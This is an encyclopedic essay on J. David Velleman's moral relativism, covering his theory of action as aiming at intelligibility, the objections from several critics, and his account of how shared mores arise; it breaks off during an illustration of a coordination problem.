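# Velleman's Moral Relativism: Moralities as Local Ways of Being Understood

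## What moral relativism claims and what it has to explain

Moral relativism is the view that there are several moralities, each truly binding on the members of some community, and none binding on everyone. It is a thesis in metaethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Absolutists reject relativism because they hold that at least some moral norms bind everyone. Nihilists also reject it, because they hold that no moral norm binds anyone. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), the American philosopher J. David Velleman defends a version of relativism in which moralities bind people because people need to make sense of one another wherever they live together.

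Velleman introduces the problem with a lawsuit. A man accused a Sherpa of murdering his elder brother. The court had the accused flogged, apparently so badly that it crippled him for life, but he maintained his innocence. His accuser kept demanding a confession and an indemnity. The court then had both men flogged at the same time, and neither changed his story. Unable to decide, it sent the case back to the prime minister, who recommended throwing dice. The accused won two throws out of three, the court declared him innocent, and the accuser had to give him a token gift.

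Most people in Europe or the English-speaking world would immediately say it was wrong to flog these men if a court near them had done it. Velleman draws on the anthropologist Robert Paul to make the proceedings less strange. Sherpas who quarrel usually have to live near each other for the rest of their lives, so the court tries less to establish what really happened than to get both sides to agree on a version of events that lets social life go on. Someone who understands this may hesitate to judge the Sherpa court as they would a court at home, and Velleman calls that hesitation the root of moral relativism.

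The story is more useful for raising the question than for answering it. Paul took the case from C. W. Cassinelli and Robert Ekvall's *A Tibetan Principality* (1969), a study of the political system of Sakya, in Tibet, so the litigants may not have been Sherpas. According to the University of Oxford's *Imperial Amnesties. Or, did Tibetans use dice to decide legal cases?*, records from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries also indicate that Tibetans threw dice when the basic facts of a case were in dispute, much as other peoples have used ordeals, and people have often believed that such methods let the divine point to the right result. If the court believed this, it was trying to find the guilty man, as an English court would, and differed only in its beliefs about how to find him, which is a difference an absolutist can easily accept.

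### Two readings of a local requirement

Absolutists can also accept that the right thing to do depends on the circumstances, which nobody in the debate denies. Antti Kauppinen (2015), in his review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, gives the example of dancing at a funeral, which is wrong where it shows disrespect but may not be wrong elsewhere. The absolutist reaches both verdicts by combining local facts with a principle that holds for everybody. An absolutist might even excuse the flogging this way, by arguing that people who can never move away from one another need some way to end a feud.

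So it takes some care to state what the relativist is adding. Suppose someone says that morality requires A in community X and B in community Y. There are two ways to take this:

- One requirement holds for everyone, everywhere: do A when in X, and do B when in Y.
- Two independent requirements exist. In X, and only there, the requirement is to do A. In Y, and only there, it is to do B.

Only the second is relativist. On the first reading, a person's community is one more circumstance for a universal rule to take into account.

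Velleman's test case is the advice "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", which applies a universal rule to follow the conventions of wherever one is, although it sounds relativist. Even a New Yorker who has never left home is subject to that rule. A relativist requirement to do as the Romans do would apply only in Rome. It would not apply in New York even in the form "if you go to Rome, do as the Romans do", because a conditional requirement that held in every city would again be a universal rule. Velleman makes the same point about language. A friend who tells a departing traveller to speak Spanish on arrival is applying a general rule to speak the local language, but locals who say "Speak Spanish here" don't need to rely on that rule.

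On this strict view, if the requirement holds only in X, people elsewhere can describe what the members of X require of one another, but they cannot truly say that the members ought to comply. Velleman accepts this limitation, and he writes of the language case that anyone who tried would be speaking out of place.

### "Wrong" and "tall"

In the chapter that gives *Foundations for Moral Relativism* its title, Velleman compares "wrong" with "tall". A man who is tall for an Mbuti, one of the forest peoples of the Congo basin, may not be tall for a Kikuyu, from Kenya. It makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. Asking whether he is tall for a human being only brings in a larger comparison class, and someone who is tall for a human is not tall for a giraffe. According to the relativist, "wrong" is incomplete in the same way. An action can be wrong for the members of a particular community,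 and there is no further question of whether it is simply wrong.

Velleman applies this to female circumcision. If the Kikuyu say that the practice is not wrong and the Mbuti say that it is, both claims may be true, since one is about what is wrong for the Kikuyu and the other about what is wrong for the Mbuti. The two groups still disagree in practice over how to treat young women, but there is no proposition that one affirms and the other denies. Some relativists say instead that the groups do contradict each other and that neither is mistaken, but Velleman thinks that such "faultless disagreement" is impossible.

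Kauppinen objects that people don't use "wrong" to mean "wrong for us". He gives the example "Torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture". The second half seems to take back the first. If "wrong" were short for "wrong for us", the remark should be no odder than saying that a man is tall but not tall for a basketball player. Kauppinen concludes that people who call torture wrong mean that it is wrong for everyone.

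He is probably right about what they mean. How much this hurts relativism depends on whether relativism has to be a claim about meaning. Paul Boghossian, himself an opponent of relativism, points out in *Three Kinds of Relativism* that before Einstein, people who called two events simultaneous did not mean simultaneous relative to a frame of reference (the standpoint from which an observer measures positions and times). Einstein discovered that there is no simultaneity of the kind they meant, only simultaneity relative to a frame. A moral relativist could similarly concede that ordinary moral talk aims at universal validity but maintain that no moral claim has it. Velleman would have to revise part of his view to argue this way, since he says that an Mbuti's "wrong" should be interpreted as "wrong for us".

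### The relativist's dilemma

Moral relativism denies that there is a universal morality, but someone who claims only this is a nihilist. A relativist also has to show that being wrong for the Mbuti is a way of being wrong, just as being tall for an Mbuti is a way of being tall.

This second half is hard to explain. Suppose a relativist says that flogging litigants was permissible for the Sherpas, though it would not be permissible for the English. She might mean that the Sherpas permitted it, or considered it permissible. That is an ethnographer's report, and a nihilist can agree with it, just as someone who does not believe in witches can agree that the villagers call a certain woman a witch. Or she might mean that the Sherpas really did nothing impermissible. Then an absolutist will ask why flogging was permissible for them when it would not be for the English. If the answer is something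 about how the Sherpas live, the relativist seems to be relying on a universal norm that allows flogging under conditions like theirs.

Boghossian, in *Relativism about Morality*, reaches the same dilemma and thinks it is inescapable. Moral claims can be made relative to circumstances or to moral codes. Relative to circumstances, perhaps everyone ought to stop for a stranded motorist on an empty road at night, but may drive on if they have an emergency of their own and others are there to help. Such claims are often true, but they apply to everyone. Boghossian ascribes the second option to Gilbert Harman, a relativist who took Einstein's treatment of simultaneity as his model. On this option, one may say that educating girls is right according to one's own code and wrong according to the Taliban's. But the Taliban could agree with both statements, and neither is a claim about what anyone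 ought to do.

Boghossian argues that the method works in physics but fails here because a moral code is a set of opinions about right and wrong, while a frame of reference is not anybody's opinion about simultaneity. He draws a comparison with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. "Phlogiston according to theory T" refers to part of the content of theory T, not to a kind of phlogiston.

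The diagnosis also suggests that a relativist needs something that differs between communities and does not consist merely in their moral opinions. Another fact about each community will not be enough, because Boghossian counts as a circumstance any fact that might bear on the moral status of an act, including facts about which codes people endorse. The relativist has to explain how belonging to a community could change which considerations count as reasons, without membership itself being one of the considerations that some rule takes into account. Boghossian assumes that codes and circumstances are the only candidates, and Velleman needs to attack that assumption.

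A more familiar objection, that relativism refutes itself, is less of a threat. If all truths were relative, relativism itself would be only relatively true, and anyone who didn't share the relativist's standpoint could ignore it. Boghossian grants that this objection does not obviously apply to a relativism restricted to morality. Velleman replies that moral relativism states a fact about norms and does not tell anyone what to do, so its own thesis does not require it to be relative to anything.

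### Mores, morality and reasons

Communities undoubtedly have mores, the ways of thinking, feeling and acting on which their members have converged. Mores cover trivial matters such as the choice of a fork or the height of a hemline, and a person can be justified in ignoring them. Morality, however, makes what Velleman calls "inexorable demands on unavoidable matters". He has to explain how mores could come to make such demands.

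Velleman rejects two simple explanations of why local mores have force. The first is that everyone has a universal duty to follow them, but relativists deny that there are universal duties. The second is that people conform because they fear punishment or want to fit in. But morality also binds people who care about neither, and the advice to take the means to one's ends looks like one universal norm applied to different situations. The force therefore has to come from the mores themselves. Velleman also declines to define morality, saying only that moralities are mores with a family resemblance to what his readers call by that name. This is consistent with his relativism, since a universal definition would be hard to reconcile with it, but it leaves the border between manners and morals vague. Because his account gives force to mores in general, he has to explain why killing someone matters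 so much more than using the wrong fork.

Velleman assumes that morality binds people by giving them reasons for acting. He uses "reason for acting" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of an action and could move someone to do it. The requirement that a reason could move someone comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in "Internal and External Reasons" that nothing is a reason for a person unless it could engage with motivations she has, so far as she is rational. A visitor might tell the judges in the Sherpa case that flogging violates a litigant's right to due process. If nothing the judges cared about could make this matter to them, even after they thought it through clearly, then on Williams's view the visitor has not given them a reason to stop, though he might do better by pointing to the men's pain.

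Velleman states this condition without arguing for it, and an absolutist can reject it. Kauppinen mentions an Aristotelian reply that if some misguided people can never be brought to see what is right, it does not follow that there is nothing for them to see. Accepting the condition also does not make someone a relativist, because the condition alone makes reasons vary from person to person with their motivations, not from community to community. If every rational agent shared some motive, as Kant believed, some reasons might even hold for everyone. Velleman needs a motive that people everywhere share but that moves them to act differently depending on where they live.

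### Velleman's version

Velleman defended the underlying theory of action in *How We Get Along* (2009). *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013) applied it to relativism, and the second edition (2015) added the chapter that contains the lawsuit. The book is a set of separate essays that, by his own account, do not add up to a theory. He does not claim to prove relativism either, but rests the case for it on two observations: people live and have lived by incompatible moral norms, and nobody has shown that any one set is universally valid. Kauppinen suspects that this demands too much of the absolutist, and that at some point the relativist has to explain why exploitation, for instance, could not be wrong everywhere. The observations do seem too weak to refute absolutism. Velleman mainly explains how local moralities could have real authority if there is no universal one.

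Unlike Harman, Velleman wants to explain where a moral code gets its authority, not only to make moral claims relative to it. His view is closer to David Wong's, and he acknowledges that the two have much in common. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong defended a "pluralistic relativism" on which moralities serve a function, which limits what an adequate morality can be like.

Velleman's answer starts from what he calls a drive toward sociality, the human need and urge to deal with others as persons. People can do this only if others can interpret them as acting for reasons. So those who live near one another converge on shared ways of thinking, feeling and acting, and these mores determine which considerations will make an action understandable to others in the community. Hagop Sarkissian, a philosopher at the City University of New York, describes normativity on this view as a human drive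 to understand and be understood. The drive is the same everywhere and gives considerations their weight as reasons, but which considerations it gives weight to depends on the way of life a community has arrived at. A Sherpa judge and an English judge could therefore have reason to treat the same two stubborn litigants differently, even if both knew all the same facts.

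## Acting so as to be understood

If a drive to understand and be understood gives reasons their force, it has to play some part whenever people act for reasons. Velleman had already argued in *How We Get Along* (2009) that it does. The book begins with an example in which you burst into tears and can't stop, but after a while you get hold of yourself, settle down and have a good cry. Your grief is the same as before, but you are now doing something that at first was only happening to you, and Velleman asks what has changed.

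Velleman restated his answer in a symposium on the book in *Abstracta*, Special Issue VII (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014). If you are crying and have noticed your grief, crying seems to you to make sense. If you couldn't think of anything to cry about, you would wonder why you were crying, and the tears would taper off. Because you do know, your understanding of what you are doing helps to keep you doing it. In Velleman's view, this turns mere behaviour into action. He thinks it also explains why people know what they are doing when they act, and how they can choose between alternatives, commit themselves in advance and act for reasons.

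For Velleman, making sense is a second-order aim, which means that it concerns how a person pursues her other aims. The motive for crying is still grief, not a wish to understand oneself. Velleman compares making sense with efficiency. Nobody can pursue efficiency alone. One has to be doing something else, such as cooking or packing, and try to do it efficiently. Similarly, someone who shuts the door against a draught wants to be warm, but she also wants her way of getting warm to make sense.

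He calls this the constitutive aim of action, meaning an aim that makes an activity the activity it is. He models this idea on belief. A daydreamer can picture himself slaying a dragon without believing he is. To believe it, he would have to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it were true. Because belief has this aim, evidence that something is true is a reason to believe it. Similarly, a reason for acting is a consideration indicating that the action would make sense.

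Velleman uses "makes sense" to mean only that one could explain the behaviour in everyday psychological terms, by tracing it to the person's motives, habits and traits. He can't mean that the behaviour is right or appropriate, because then he would be explaining reasons by appeal to reasons.

### Playing oneself

Someone who acts starts with a conception of herself, which covers her lasting traits and what she currently wants and feels. From this she works out what it would make sense for such a person to do, and she expects to do it. Her wish to make sense adds to the motives she already has for doing it, and so she acts as she expected. Expectations usually have to follow the facts, but this one helps to bring about the action.

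Velleman compares a person who acts so as to be understood to an actor. A method actor who plays a grieving man summons real sadness and expresses it as his character would. If he is improvising, he must also decide what the character does. In Velleman's picture of ordinary life, people improvise too, but they play themselves, with their own feelings and in their actual circumstances.

People can make the part and the person match by changing either one. A timid man may think of himself as brave, act bravely because of it, and so become braver. If he fails, he has tried to enact a trait he doesn't have, which is how Velleman explains weakness of will. Because people can't work out beforehand which versions of themselves will succeed, Velleman (2009), in *Theory*, the book's sixth chapter, describes practical reasoning as an experimental discipline that proceeds by trial and error. He acknowledges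 that the comparison with actors has limits. In *Meaning*, the next chapter, he notes that an improviser on stage also tries to further the drama and make a good story.

Velleman finds evidence in social psychology for the wish to make sense. In experiments, people induced to assert something came to believe it, and people induced to choose something came to want it. People led to attribute an emotion to themselves began to show that emotion. Velleman takes such results to show that people want their behaviour and their self-conceptions to agree. He thinks most of this happens unconsciously, and calls practical reasoning "the conscious tip of this unconscious iceberg". But the experiments can show at most that human beings have this tendency, and Velleman wants to say that nobody could act without it.

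### What makes a character believable

In the relativism book Velleman reaches a similar theory by another route, starting from Second Life, an online world in which each user controls a humanlike figure called an avatar. In make-believe, a child can turn a pirate ship into a spaceship by saying so, but a Second Life user who wants a ship has to make the avatar build or buy one. Users act from their own curiosity and desires. With practice they stop thinking about the keyboard, just as a tennis player doesn't think about making the racket hit the ball, only about hitting it. Velleman concludes that users really act in the virtual world, with a fictional body. By the same reasoning, he says, a person's own body is her default avatar.

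Velleman is most interested in how users act in character. Weaklings with muscular avatars swagger. If a Wall Street banker's avatar is a ponytailed man with a guitar around his neck, she acts like a jazz musician. To explain this, he turns to the people who design artificial characters.

Velleman calls programs rationally independent if they can carry out open-ended tasks on their own by setting goals and revising plans. Such programs, he remarks, can be quite clever and still seem to have no mind. Designers call a program believable if it seems to behave like a person. The US Navy wanted both qualities in a program to replace a "detailer", who negotiates with sailors by email about their next posting. Computer scientists at the University of Memphis designed the program, which had to match openings with each sailor's skills, preferences and family needs. It also had to coax and persuade,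 and the Navy wanted sailors to forget that they were writing to a computer. The designers therefore included a model of the emotions, and programmed the system to show impatience with sailors who got in touch at the last moment.

The pioneering work on believable characters came from the Oz Project, a group of computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University who looked for advice in the writings of actors and film animators. One of them, A. Bryan Loyall, drew up a list of requirements in his doctoral dissertation of 1997. Velleman discusses four of them:

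- Personality, which includes individual tastes and ways of speaking and moving as well as general traits such as extroversion.
- The expression of emotion.
- Self-motivation, or acting of one's own accord instead of only responding to stimuli.
- Consistency of expression. Face, posture, movement and voice must all convey one message at every moment, because even a brief lapse breaks the illusion.

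Loyall explains self-motivation as acting on one's own drives and desires, but Velleman draws a different lesson from Loyall's example. The example comes from the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, who recalled that before 1930 no Disney character really appeared to think. Mickey Mouse would notice something, realise that he needed an idea quickly, find one and carry out the gag. Then someone animated a dog that looked into the camera and snorted, and the dog seemed to have come to life. Mickey already had desires and worked out how to satisfy them, so doing so can't be what made the dog seem alive. According to Velleman, the dog looked as if it knew that people were watching and meant them to take the snort as disdain.

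Velleman finds the same quality in people who pass the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to call a computer intelligent if someone who exchanged typed messages with it took it for a person. Velleman points out that people take this test too, since anyone who sends an instant message has to write something the recipient won't mistake for spam. Spam can be intelligible, but a human correspondent also shows how she has understood the last message and adapts her next one to how the other person seems to have understood her.

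This is how Velleman explains the swagger. Users of Second Life want others to be able to interpret them, and people interpret what someone says partly by how he looks. When a down-and-out musician asks about the Dow Jones average, people wonder whether he is joking. Offline, too, a musician who puts on a suit and picks up a briefcase will begin to act like a banker, and in time to think and feel like one.

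The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a theory of action. Velleman's evidence from Second Life is what users say about themselves, and he considers only committed users who keep a single avatar. Loyall's list describes what makes an audience accept a character as a person, but the cartoon dog came across as an agent even though it was only a drawing. To get from believability to agency, Velleman has to add that a wish to be interpretable moves people even when nobody else is there to interpret them. He says this in a footnote, where he suggests that a person who is bored and alone picks a recognised way of being bored so as to be interpretable to himself. This relies on the aim of self-understanding from *How We Get Along*, an aim that critics have attacked on several grounds.

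### "Kinda Kantian"

Velleman calls his position a "Kinda Kantian metaethics". Kant thought that moral requirements follow from the nature of practical reason, and that immoral people are therefore irrational. Williams thought that morality is optional for people whose motives it doesn't engage. Velleman agrees with Williams that a reason has to engage some motive, but denies that reasons must therefore vary with people's personalities. There might be one motive that everyone who can act for reasons must have. If the wish to make sense is that motive, the standard of making sense applies to everyone who acts, whatever else they want.

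This is a standard for actions, but not yet a morality. Velleman then argues that people who want to make sense do best by cooperating, since they can understand themselves more simply and reliably as part of a way of life that others share and are honest about. Practical reasoning therefore favours ways of life with "universality, transparency, and mutuality", and Velleman calls it "pro-moral" to that extent. But it does not require anyone to act morally on a given occasion, and a person can make perfect sense while behaving badly.

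In his review of *How We Get Along*, Hazlett (2009) points out that Velleman's view leads to a kind of conservatism. If people can't make good, honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles, then on this view they shouldn't give them up. Hazlett thinks the same would seem to go for a committed racist who can't make sense of herself sharing a drinking fountain with people of a race she hates.

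Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, argues that some vicious people would make no more sense to themselves or to others if they reformed, and that a person may even make more sense by becoming worse. Velleman discusses someone whose laziness frustrates her ambitions, and claims that she would make more sense if she overcame it. Rees points out that she might also resolve the conflict by giving up her ambitions.

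Velleman can admit that some villains are intelligible, since he never claimed that every villain is irrational. Rees's cases are a bigger problem for his claim that the wish to make sense pulls people towards morality. That claim is about how shared ways of life develop "in the very long run", so a few individuals can't refute it. But they do show that the claim doesn't follow from his theory of action alone, and that he would need evidence about how communities actually change. A relativist has less reason than Kant to regret this gap between the theory of action and morality, because absolutism would be true if a single aim led all agents to the same morality.

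### Does every action aim at making sense?

Hazlett gives the example of eating a bagel with cream cheese and bacon because he is hungry. Eating it makes sense, but he denies that he is trying to do something that makes sense. Crediting him with this further motive gives him "one thought too many", Williams's phrase for a man who wonders whether morality permits him to save his own wife.

If the objection concerns what goes through people's minds, Velleman has a good answer. The aim governs how people pursue their other aims, and they are mostly unaware of it. In his reply to Schapiro, he recalls a passage quoted in the book in which another philosopher's thoughts follow a psychologically intelligible order rather than a logical one. That philosopher made sense to himself without paying any attention to his own psychology.

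It is still unclear how anyone could tell that the aim is there. The crying case suggests testing whether Hazlett would stop chewing if he suddenly had no idea why he was eating. Presumably he would, but that would show only that bewilderment can interrupt an action. Noise can interrupt a conversation, and it doesn't follow that people converse in order to avoid noise. Hazlett suspects that his objection misses the main point, which is that making sense is the standard by which actions succeed or fail, whether or not anybody cares about it. On that reading, however, Velleman loses the link to motivation that he accepted from Williams.

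As a more direct counterexample, Rees argues that people can deliberately act in ways that make no sense given either their own conceptions of themselves or anyone else's. A cautious accountant might bet her savings because it is the last thing that she or anyone who knows her would expect. One could reply that this makes sense after all, as a rebellion against her own caution. Velleman says something similar in the relativism book about people who need to seem dangerous. They may have to act unintelligibly, but they must still know how others will try to interpret them, to make sure that the others fail. However, one could give this kind of reply about any deliberate act. If every such act makes sense, the aim of making sense rules nothing out, and it can't explain why people have more reason to do one thing than another.

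Tamar Schapiro, a philosopher at Stanford, raises a related objection about what making sense amounts to. She first questions the comparison with the theatre. Schapiro says that an audience watching bad acting understands what is going on but is bored, because it had hoped to escape into the world of the play. Velleman answers that people can lose themselves in a play only if the characters are believable, which requires their behaviour to fit their traits and circumstances. He also grants that the comparison is imperfect. This seems to be an adequate reply to her point about the theatre.

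Schapiro's everyday example is harder to deal with. She sits down to grade papers, and an hour later she finds that she has been browsing the web, answering emails and shopping. She might naturally say that she doesn't know what she has been doing. She suspects that this is a failure of communication between parts of a divided mind, and that Velleman is concerned with something else. Velleman replies that he means exactly the clear-sightedness she describes. Yet he defines making sense as being explicable by one's motives and habits, and a habitual procrastinator can easily explain the lost hour. She could have predicted it, and an hour of steady work would have surprised her more. Velleman can say that she failed to live up to the conception of herself she had when she sat down, but he would then need to explain why that conception counts for more than the more accurate one of herself as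 a procrastinator.

Justin D'Arms, the third critic in the symposium, raises the same problem about values. Velleman holds that the funny is what it makes sense to laugh at, and he treats other values the same way. D'Arms imagines a man who laughs at a joke because he is attracted to the woman telling it, and who sees the next day that it wasn't funny. His laughter made perfect sense under the circumstances. Velleman concedes that the case appears to refute him, and adopts a solution he finds in D'Arms's own remarks. People learn that drink, excitement and the laughter of others affect their reactions generally, so they can set these influences aside when they ask whether a joke is funny. The solution may work, but it means that some of what makes a reaction intelligible has no bearing on whether it is appropriate. D'Arms had warned that Velleman would then need to explain which kinds of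 intelligibility count.

### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch has a different objection to all attempts to derive norms from the nature of action. Chess players aim at checkmate, and this aim determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, a player has no reason to advance her rook, however good the move. The aim of chess gives her reasons only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a creature that lacks the constitutive aim but is otherwise very similar to an agent, and asks why anyone should be an agent instead of a shmagent. If the answer requires a further reason, then not all reasons come from the nature of action.

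Velleman has replied in print that someone without the aim is not engaged in practical reasoning, and so is in no position to demand reasons for acting. He also asks whether the question is supposed to come from an agent making a choice or from a shmagent making what he calls an "autonomish shmoice".

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, accepts the conclusion and repairs the argument. Velleman describes the aim as inescapable for agents, but Silverstein points out that people escape agency all the time, for instance by falling asleep. An agent can sensibly ask whether to take a sleeping pill, or whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The ordinary standard for actions answers these questions because they are about what to do, even when the answer is that he should stop being an agent. But a shmagent can't ask for reasons at all. If it can't do anything on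 the basis of reasoning, it has no more reasons for acting than a squirrel. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, agrees that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

This looks like an adequate answer to Enoch if Velleman is right about what acting for a reason is. Silverstein explicitly takes Velleman's description of action for granted, because Enoch had offered to do so. He also assumes that only creatures capable of reasoning can have reasons, which Enoch appears to reject. But Hazlett and Rees dispute Velleman's description. If people can deliberate and choose without aiming to make sense, they are still agents, unlike squirrels, and Velleman has misdescribed them. Enoch's question is therefore a less serious problem for the theory than the examples of the bagel and the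 reckless accountant.

### One motive for all agents, or a human one

Phil Clark, of the University of Toronto, grants Velleman his account of reasons and argues that it still doesn't give him what he wants from Kant. Clark's argument turns on the difference between two claims:

- Whenever someone performs an action, she aims to make sense in performing that action.
- There is one motive, the wish to make sense, that everyone who performs any action must have.

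The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone searching for her keys wants to find her keys, and someone searching for a dog wants to find the dog, but there need be nothing that all searchers want to find, and they don't need a general desire to find things. In the same way, Clark may want to make sense in cooking shrimp Alfredo, while a person who has never heard of the dish wants to make sense in doing something else. If agents have only specific desires like these, they have no motive in common, and Velleman can't use one to show that some reasons hold for everybody. Clark adds that even a shared motive wouldn't be enough, because what makes sense for each person might always depend on her other desires, which can differ.

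Velleman replies that Clark has made the aim too narrow. Before Clark decided to cook shrimp Alfredo, he had no aim that concerned shrimp Alfredo in particular. He was choosing among several options, and an aim that applied to only one of them couldn't have guided the choice. He must have wanted to do whichever made the most sense. Searching is different, because someone who is still wondering whether to look for her keys doesn't yet have the aim of finding them.

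The reply shows that the aim must cover all the options in a given choice, but not quite that a single motive lies behind every choice. A person might want, each time she chooses, to take the option that makes the most sense, without these wishes coming from a more general one. Velleman says that only a general aim would fit with people's desire to understand the world around them. That is plausible enough of human beings, but it doesn't show that every possible agent has such an aim.

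Clark himself suggests that Velleman might stop looking for a motive that every agent must have and settle for one that human beings can't help having. Velleman already says in *How We Get Along* that people can't help trying to understand themselves, except temporarily, when they sleep, daydream or lose themselves in an activity.

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman mostly relies on a premise of this weaker kind, the human drive toward sociality. He still describes the need to be interpretable as constitutive of agency, but his arguments about communities usually depend instead on the fact that people who live near one another have to interact. Even people who mind their own business need to see that others' actions are harmless and to make their own look harmless. The need to interact also puts pressure on neighbours to think and act alike. Velleman can say this without claiming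 that Hazlett wants to make sense when he bites into his bagel, or that every conceivable agent would have the same drive. Enoch's shmagents and Clark's two claims hardly bear on this argument.

Velleman then has to accept that such reasons hold only for creatures with the drive. A relativist can accept this more easily than Kant could, because he isn't trying to bind all rational beings. But Velleman also says that morality binds people who have no desire to fit in, so the drive has to be more basic than that desire. Rees's vicious people also remain a problem, because a bully's neighbours may understand him very well and know exactly what to expect of him.

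## Why people who deal with one another come to think and act alike

Velleman speaks of a drive toward sociality rather than a desire for it, because the drive has no single definite object. One can describe it as a drive to connect with others, to function as a person among persons, or simply to be a person. A man who doesn't care whether anyone likes him may still want to haggle over a price, win an argument or get his neighbours to leave him alone, and he can do none of these unless other people treat him as a person. In that sense the drive is more basic than the desire to fit in. Kauppinen disputes much of what Velleman builds on this drive, but finds it plausible that human beings have it.

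Velleman's account of how mores arise from this drive has roughly five steps:

1. People need to deal with others as persons, and feel an urge to.
2. To do so, they have to interpret one another, and they have to do it quickly.
3. Quick interpreters assume that the other person believes and desires what they do themselves.
4. People who want others to understand them therefore do best to believe and desire what others assume they do.
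5. Since everyone is in this position, they converge on shared mores.

Velleman calls this explanation "speculative sociology" and says readers may take it as one illustration of how a relativist could fill in the theory. He supports it mostly with ideas from philosophy and sociology and with everyday examples.

Velleman explains why interpretation matters so much by extending his comparison with the Turing test to every interaction. If someone fails this social test, others may decide that he is mentally ill, or "just too weird to bother with", and break off the conversation. So whatever people want from an interaction, they also need to show that they are fit to take part.

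### Charity

The third step comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how someone could come to understand an unknown language. His teacher W. V. Quine had imagined a linguist who hears a speaker exclaim "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the linguist has too many unknowns, because what the speaker says depends both on what his words mean and on what he believes. If "gavagai" means "rabbit", he probably believes that he has seen a rabbit, but if it means "ghost", he may believe that he has seen a ghost. The linguist needs to know either the meaning or the belief to work out the other.

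Davidson's solution is for the linguist to assume that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place. She would believe that a rabbit was there, so she guesses that he is talking about a rabbit. She also assumes that his beliefs are logically coherent. She then tests her guesses against what he says later, and revises her views about his words and his beliefs together until they fit his behaviour as a whole. These two assumptions are called the principle of charity. She makes them out of necessity rather than kindness, because Davidson thought that if she couldn't find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, there would be nothing to interpret.

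Davidson meant this as a claim about all interpretation, however much time and evidence the interpreter has. The linguist may turn out to be wrong about any particular belief, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, charity is a presupposition of interpreting anyone at all, not just a way to get started. According to Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, it follows that any successful interpreter will find other people's beliefs largely true and largely like her own.

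Velleman uses a weaker version of Davidson's argument, claiming only that people have to be charitable in practice because they interpret one another quickly. They need something like ready-made routines for making sense of others, and the most readily available routines come from their own beliefs and desires. This is easier to accept than Davidson's claim about what interpretation requires in principle, and it suits Velleman's purpose better. Davidson's argument applies to any two speakers, including a New Yorker and a Sherpa who have never met, so it can't explain why New Yorkers are more like one another than like Sherpas. The need to interpret people quickly arises only among those who deal with one another.

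### Generosity

Velleman pairs the interpreter's charity with what he calls generosity, on the part of the person being interpreted. If your neighbours assume that you believe and desire as they do, you can help them understand you by believing and desiring that way. They have the same reason to live up to your assumptions about them.

Velleman finds both halves of this idea in Alfred Schutz, a philosopher who influenced the sociologists known as ethnomethodologists. Schutz wrote that to understand another member of his group he had to apply the group's "system of typifications", meaning its concepts of typical actions, and that to make himself understandable he had to use the same system in planning what to do. Schutz was writing about shared concepts. Velleman's claim that people must share beliefs and desires goes further, because two people can have the same concept of revenge without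 both wanting it.

Where people converge depends on the subject. For beliefs the obvious meeting point is the facts. Feelings leave more room, within the limits of human nature, and Velleman gives several examples of why people need to agree on them anyway:

- Others need to know whether you are serious. Telling them that you are won't help unless they can already tell that you say it seriously. So there have to be matters that people generally take seriously and others that they generally joke about, and you had better feel the same way about most of them.
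- Others need to know whether you are angry, preferably without asking, in case you are. It helps if everyone knows what sort of thing makes people angry, and which things people ordinarily pass over without comment.
- People will assume that you are angry if someone has offended you. It therefore helps if everyone knows which kinds of treatment give offence, and if you take offence at those and not at others.

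### Being ordinary

Velleman connects this with an essay by the American sociologist Harvey Sacks, *On doing "being ordinary"* (1985). Sacks died in 1975, and his student Gail Jefferson assembled the essay from lectures he gave between 1969 and 1971. Grilli (2018), in *On doing 'being a misfit'*, quotes its main claim, that being ordinary is a job that takes effort and training. People who watch television in the evening know that this is how one has a usual evening, so it is no coincidence that they do what millions of others are doing.

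Sacks says that even when people are bored on a dull afternoon, they would rather be bored in the usual way than find out whether examining the wall would be less boring. Velleman suggests that the usual way might be to flip through an old magazine without taking anything in or stare into the fridge without being hungry. Sacks thinks that people who try affairs, drugs or crime also have the experience that others usually have. Velleman adds that someone who gave up an evening of television to rob an all-night grocery would still rob it in the ordinary way, because he would have seen it done on television.

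These examples show that people stick to familiar patterns even when they could do almost anything, but they don't show why. Habit would explain the fridge example as well as a wish to be interpretable would, especially if nobody else is in the kitchen.

Another of Sacks's examples fits Velleman's explanation better. If you see a car crash, it may ruin your day, and you may call a friend to talk about it. But if a friend who had no connection with the victims became as upset as you were, or more so, you would find it strange and might even feel wronged. People evidently expect certain feelings from one another, and someone who reacts differently becomes harder to deal with. The example also shows that people can share ways of feeling without all feeling the same, since the witness and the friend both know that they are supposed to react differently.

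Velleman allows many exceptions. People can be eccentric, as long as they share much more with others than they do differently. An odd sense of humour still has to be recognisable as a sense of humour, which laughing at manhole covers would not be. An unusual way of dressing must not look like an inability to dress. Hobbies are the safest exceptions because other people rarely have to interpret them on the spot. Someone who takes bottle caps seriously can do so at home or with other collectors. People can also keep secrets, deceive others or be inscrutable, but only occasionally, or they will fail the social Turing test.

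### Two ways to show anger

What is ordinary depends on what people all do, so they can't simply find out what is ordinary and then do it. Velleman calls this a classic coordination problem.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how such a problem works. Suppose that members of a community show anger in one of two ways. Some raise their voices and the rest go silent, and each person recognises anger only by the sign he uses himself. Let p be the share who raise their voices. A newcomer who raises his voice at a randomly chosen member gets his anger across with probability p. If he goes silent, he gets it across with probability 1 − p. Getting it across is worth 1 to him, but silence comes easier to him, and this is worth a further 0.2 whether or not anyone understands. He does better to raise his voice if

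p > (1 − p) + 0.2, that is, if p > 0.6.

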